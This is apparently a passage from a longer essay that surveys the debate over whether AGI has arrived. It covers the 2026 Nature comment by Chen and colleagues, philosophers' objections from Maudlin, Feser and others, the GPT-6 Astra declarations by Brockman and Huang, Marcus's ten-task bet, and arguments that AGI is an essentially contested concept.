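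In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis accused them of shifting the goalposts. Marcus and Davis objected that the models could not reliably count, multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess. They also denied that a wide range of uses amounts to general intelligence. Graphics chips were developed for video games and later used to train AI, but that does not make them intelligent. According to Marcus and Davis, Shane Legg agreed that the essay had lowered the standard for AGI.

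The complaint about reliability was fair in 2023, though the examples are now out of date. The comparison with graphics chips is weaker, because people can give a chatbot a new task just by describing it, without the programmer a chip would need.

Agüera y Arcas still holds his view. In a September 2026 Scientific American article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes him as saying that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He treats generality and ability as separate dimensions, so a calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Predicting the next word in any text requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and he thinks a machine gains a much broader ability by mastering language. He accepts that people are different, since someone with brain damage can lose language and still play chess.

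DeepMind's Levels of AGI classed the same chatbots as "Emerging AGI", its first level. Agüera y Arcas and DeepMind's researchers therefore largely agreed about what the models could do, but disagreed about whether reaching that level meant AGI had arrived.

### The argument in Nature

A stronger claim appeared in February 2026, when Nature published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by four researchers from the University of California San Diego: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. They answered yes, starting from the premise that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Such a system needs breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning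 strong performance within those areas.

Their argument is an inference to the best explanation, which accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. It runs roughly as follows:

1. We cannot look inside other people's heads to check that they understand.
2. We judge them intelligent from their conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, because intelligence best explains what we observe.
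3. Current language models produce evidence of the same kind, and often more of it than we ask of a person.
4. The usual objections demand things that general intelligence does not require.
5. By the standard we apply to people, the models are therefore generally intelligent.

Chen and colleagues argue that no single test is decisive, so they grade the evidence on three levels. Erika Johnson describes these levels in the university's account of the comment.

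| Level | Evidence required | Do current models provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not needed, since few people provide it either |

GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test supports the claim for the first level. The case for the second level has the same weaknesses as the exams behind the "PhD-level" label, and "competent practical reasoning" is harder to establish than an olympiad medal. Four months earlier, the best AI agent had completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

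Chen and colleagues also list what general intelligence does not require. It need not be perfect, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or universal, since no person can do everything. No human can control eight arms independently, for example, as an octopus can. It also need not work as a human brain does or exceed human ability. They add that speed and profitability may result from intelligence but do not define it.

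They answer the most common objections in a similar way. The replies in this table come from Johnson's account and from passages in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Models make things up | People have false memories and cognitive biases, and often assert them confidently |
| They have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech |
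| They have no goals of their own | An oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first |
| They have no model of the world | Having one only requires predicting what would happen if things were different |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took one |

### Parrots, goals and learning

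Critics often call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns from their training data without understanding. Chen and colleagues consider a version of this charge that implies models must fail on truly new problems. Olympiad medals are evidence against that prediction because the organisers set new problems each year, and the later proofs of open problems are stronger evidence.

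A narrower version persisted in the comments on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports. Several commenters argued that models can only interpolate, or fill gaps between examples they have seen, and cannot extrapolate beyond them. One saw no reason to expect original proofs, but AI systems have since produced them. Another replied that the distinction hardly applies to language models, because their data have so many dimensions that almost any new input lies outside the range of the examples, and because nobody knows exactly what the training text contained.

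The blog's owner, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter, gave a better example of a limit. Judges sometimes decide cases for political or economic reasons that they leave out of their written opinions. A model trained on those opinions learns only the official reasons, so it decides cases more like a law student than a judge. One reader answered that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, since an intelligent foreigner who had read only the opinions would make the same mistake. But an employer who needs to predict a judge's decision would prefer someone who knows the court.

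The reply about goals drew sharper criticism. Will Conner, writing on Daily Nous, thought it plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals when its situation changes, and objected that the oracle comparison simply assumes otherwise. A manager put in charge of a failing branch without being told what is wrong, for example, has to choose what to fix first, while an oracle would wait to be asked. On Leiter Reports, a defender of the models answered that they already set themselves smaller goals while solving a problem, and that companies avoid giving them larger ones because unpredictable goals would be dangerous. This answers the charge that the technology cannot choose its own goals, but a system that does not yet choose them has not demonstrated the ability.

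Daniel Story found an inconsistency in how Chen and colleagues answer the objection that general intelligence requires a body. They call this requirement an "anthropocentric bias", yet they define general intelligence by what humans can do. If controlling a body is a cognitive task, a system without one lacks a human cognitive ability. The word "almost" in their definition allows this exception, but they do not say how many exceptions it allows.

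Two chess masters who play equally well have the same skill, but in Chollet's terms the one who learned in a year is the more intelligent. The chess comparison therefore works as a reply only for someone who already defines intelligence by what a system can do, not by how efficiently it learns. The comment about human error has a similar gap. A reader of Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which questions fall outside their expertise, while a model's mistakes are much harder to predict.

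### Whether behaviour is enough

In both discussions, Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected to the whole method of judging intelligence by behavior. A machine that looked up its answers in a table listing every possible typed conversation, each with a sensible reply, would behave perfectly, yet nobody would call it intelligent. The same outputs can therefore come from an intelligent system or an unintelligent one.

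Such a table could never exist. If a judge's messages came to 500 characters from an alphabet of 30, there would be 30⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs, or more than 10⁷³⁸, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossible but thinks this doesn't matter to his argument, because he only wants to show that intelligence is not the same as good behaviour.

Maudlin is right about that, but an inference to the best explanation is about actual systems, and an impossible table cannot explain what they do. His more useful point is that anyone making such an inference should use all the available evidence, including how the system came about. We can recognise fruit in a shop at a glance, but we would look more closely if we knew that someone had spent years making convincing fakes. Similarly, a model trained on human writing can produce intelligent-looking answers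 in ways that a person without a phone cannot. This is a good reason to test models with new problems and study how they work. But Maudlin assumes his conclusion when he adds that language models "prove" an unintelligent system can produce such answers.

The philosopher Edward Feser goes further and denies that behavioural evidence could ever settle the matter. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he makes three complaints about the definition. It is circular if "cognitive tasks" just means tasks that require intelligence. It is too broad because an imitation of intelligence would also satisfy it, just as imitation gold would satisfy the definition "a yellowish metal". It lists results of intelligence, such as mathematics and science, instead of its essence, which for Feser is forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one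 proposition to another.

Feser also rejects the inference to the best explanation. Nobody asks whether real magic best explains a magician's trick, because the magician's methods can only produce an illusion. Feser thinks the same is true of computers because they respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meaning, and that better training would only make the illusion more convincing.

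The analogy depends on already knowing what the methods can and cannot produce. We know this about sleight of hand, but whether computation can produce understanding is the question in dispute. Feser has to show that simulated reasoning is like a simulated fire, which heats nothing, rather than a simulated calculation, which still gives the correct total. One of his readers raised the related objection that people also learn language through physical signals, such as sounds and the behaviour of others, so Feser has to explain how they get from those signals to meaning.

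The same reader noted that a machine able to do every job or make revolutionary discoveries would change the world whether or not it was "really" intelligent. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had answered this kind of objection in 2023 by distinguishing empirical criticisms from prescriptive ones. Empirical criticisms predict that some method will fail, which a good test can disprove, while prescriptive ones require the machine to work in a certain way however well it performs. They rejected such requirements and said anyone unhappy with a test should improve it.

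Salvaggio's criticism in Tech Policy Press is about whether a machine performs its function at all. A lonely person may feel consoled by a chatbot while becoming more isolated, so the user would say it works and a therapist might say it does not. Behaviour alone cannot show who is right until someone specifies what consoling is supposed to achieve.

*Turing cycles*, a blog post on the Nature comment, objects to the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence. It treats such intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, which AI has in one sense and lacks in another. The post also objects to the term AGI because it reminds people of film robots such as C-3PO, even when a writer means something more modest. Kenny Easwaran made a more technical version of the first point on Daily Nous. Turing showed that a universal machine can carry out any computation that any other Turing machine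 can, and Easwaran suspects that people have wrongly applied this idea to intelligence. People and language models may have different ranges of ability, with neither more general than the other.

Chen and colleagues did not reply in either discussion. They do partly answer *Turing cycles*, because they accept that there is no exact threshold and argue from clear cases, with people on one side and pocket calculators on the other. But this argument works best for systems that resemble one of these, and a model that can win an olympiad medal yet miscount overlapping keys resembles neither.

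### The declarations about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era". He said that people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

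Huang's post mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI" (The Next Web, 2026). Huang had also declared AGI before, and according to TechSpot (2026) he sounded both times like someone trying to sell more chips. Without a definition, there is little besides this commercial interest by which to judge his claim, though the interest does not make it false. The market didn't care, according to the headline of *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026).

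The AGI Society tried to supply the missing evidence by checking Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. Astra had direct results on several. It had scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, and had nearly completed the hardest level of FrontierMath. OpenAI also reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests use of ordinary software; 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0's command-line tasks; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam; and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

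For two older tests, the Society found evidence only from earlier GPT models. In Turing's imitation game, GPT-4.5 had done well only when told to play a particular character, so the result does not show how Astra would do. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. It suited programs whose every rule a person had written, but it may be too easy for a language model because, as Bergen told Johnson, researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

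No one directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions. The Society's survey of proposals includes the coffee test and the robot college student, which a language model could not attempt without a robot.

It also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Astra formalized and checked the proposed Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI disclosed within days of the declarations, but did not produce it. This matters for Huang's claim, which was about Astra, but would matter less under OpenAI's charter, which uses the plural "systems".

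### Ten tasks and two missing abilities

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, he called the post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" and referred to a list of ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The tasks are, in brief:

1. Follow the plot, characters and jokes of a new film.
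2. Understand a new novel equally well.
3. Write short biographies without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar.
9. Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.
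10. Turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on at least eight of the tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Astra's results are directly relevant to two of them. It learned the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly, though they are much simpler than most commercial video games. It also formalized the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, but that task covers proofs of every kind.

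Forrester, a consultancy, objected that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. The threshold of eight supports this objection, because only seven tasks can be completed without prize-winning work. A system that completed all seven would still need a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel-quality discovery. Hardly any human could meet that standard. Completing eight tasks would therefore be strong evidence of generality, but it is unreasonable as a minimum requirement, and falling short of it would not refute Huang.

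Two pioneers of AGI research named abilities they thought were still missing. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet or use vast computing power on the simplest query. He said it would be more compact than a person, and would learn and reason better after reading far less. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it was faster than he was but did only things he could do himself. He thought it lacked a creative spark. Musser also mentions limits on how current models learn.

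Bach's standard is close to Chollet's emphasis on efficient learning, but it requires more than human efficiency. Goertzel's remark could support the other side. He is an accomplished researcher, so a machine whose work he could just about match would be well above the typical person, who is Legg's standard for minimal AGI. Goertzel's complaint about creativity is harder to dismiss, but creativity is hard to score, which is why Burnell and colleagues left it out of their framework.

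### AGI as a contested concept

The dispute over Astra resembled one from 2023, when researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. Critics mostly accepted their account of what the model did but denied that this behavior amounted to general intelligence.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that we cannot expect more evidence about AI to end disputes over whether AGI has arrived. The argument draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who described certain terms in politics, art and morality as essentially contested. Calling a painting "art" is partly praise, so two critics can agree about every brushstroke and still disagree about whether to call it art. Aguilera Briones thinks "intelligence" works in a similar way, but does not insist that it meets all of Gallie's conditions.

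To show the effect, Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against several kinds of definition.

| What the definition measures | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | AGI |
| Ability to replace paid workers | Undecided without evidence from employment |
| Level of ability and breadth, as in DeepMind's Levels | Not AGI |
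| A human-like cognitive profile | Not AGI |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Not AGI |
| Nothing, because the term is too vague to use | No yes-or-no answer |

The evidence came from 2024 and 2025, before Astra mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, so the verdict on learning is the most likely to have changed. The result is also partly circular, since a claim about performance will satisfy a definition based on performance. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, and says others still need to repeat the exercise. Even so, the table shows how two people could accept the same test results and reach opposite verdicts without either making a factual mistake.

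Aguilera Briones would therefore also ask who wrote any given definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies the result and who may change the rules. Huang's declaration fails at the first step because there is no definition to examine.

Other researchers think that a measurable definition could settle the matter. Burnell and colleagues, who proposed the percentile profiles, complain that people often use "AGI" as shorthand for many kinds of capable system. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that the AI debate has largely ignored psychometrics, the science of mental testing, which already has a measurable definition of general intelligence. Psychologists use *g* to mean the common factor behind people's results on different mental tests, and can calculate how much of the variation in scores it explains.

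But a common factor alone does not set a threshold. If three models scored 10%, 20% and 30% on every test, their results would be perfectly consistent, yet all three might be far below human level, so someone would still have to choose the human standard. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) concludes from the long controversy over human intelligence testing that "human-level" is neither a neutral target nor a single threshold, and treats benchmarks as probably necessary but not sufficient evidence. The computer scientist Toby Walsh thinks there may never be a single test, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

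Astronomers had a similar argument over whether Pluto was a planet, though they agreed about its size and orbit. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition that excluded it. Many people still call Pluto a planet, but astronomers now have an official usage. A measurable definition of AGI could likewise settle what the term means in a contract or a law, provided the parties adopted it before they knew which systems would pass.
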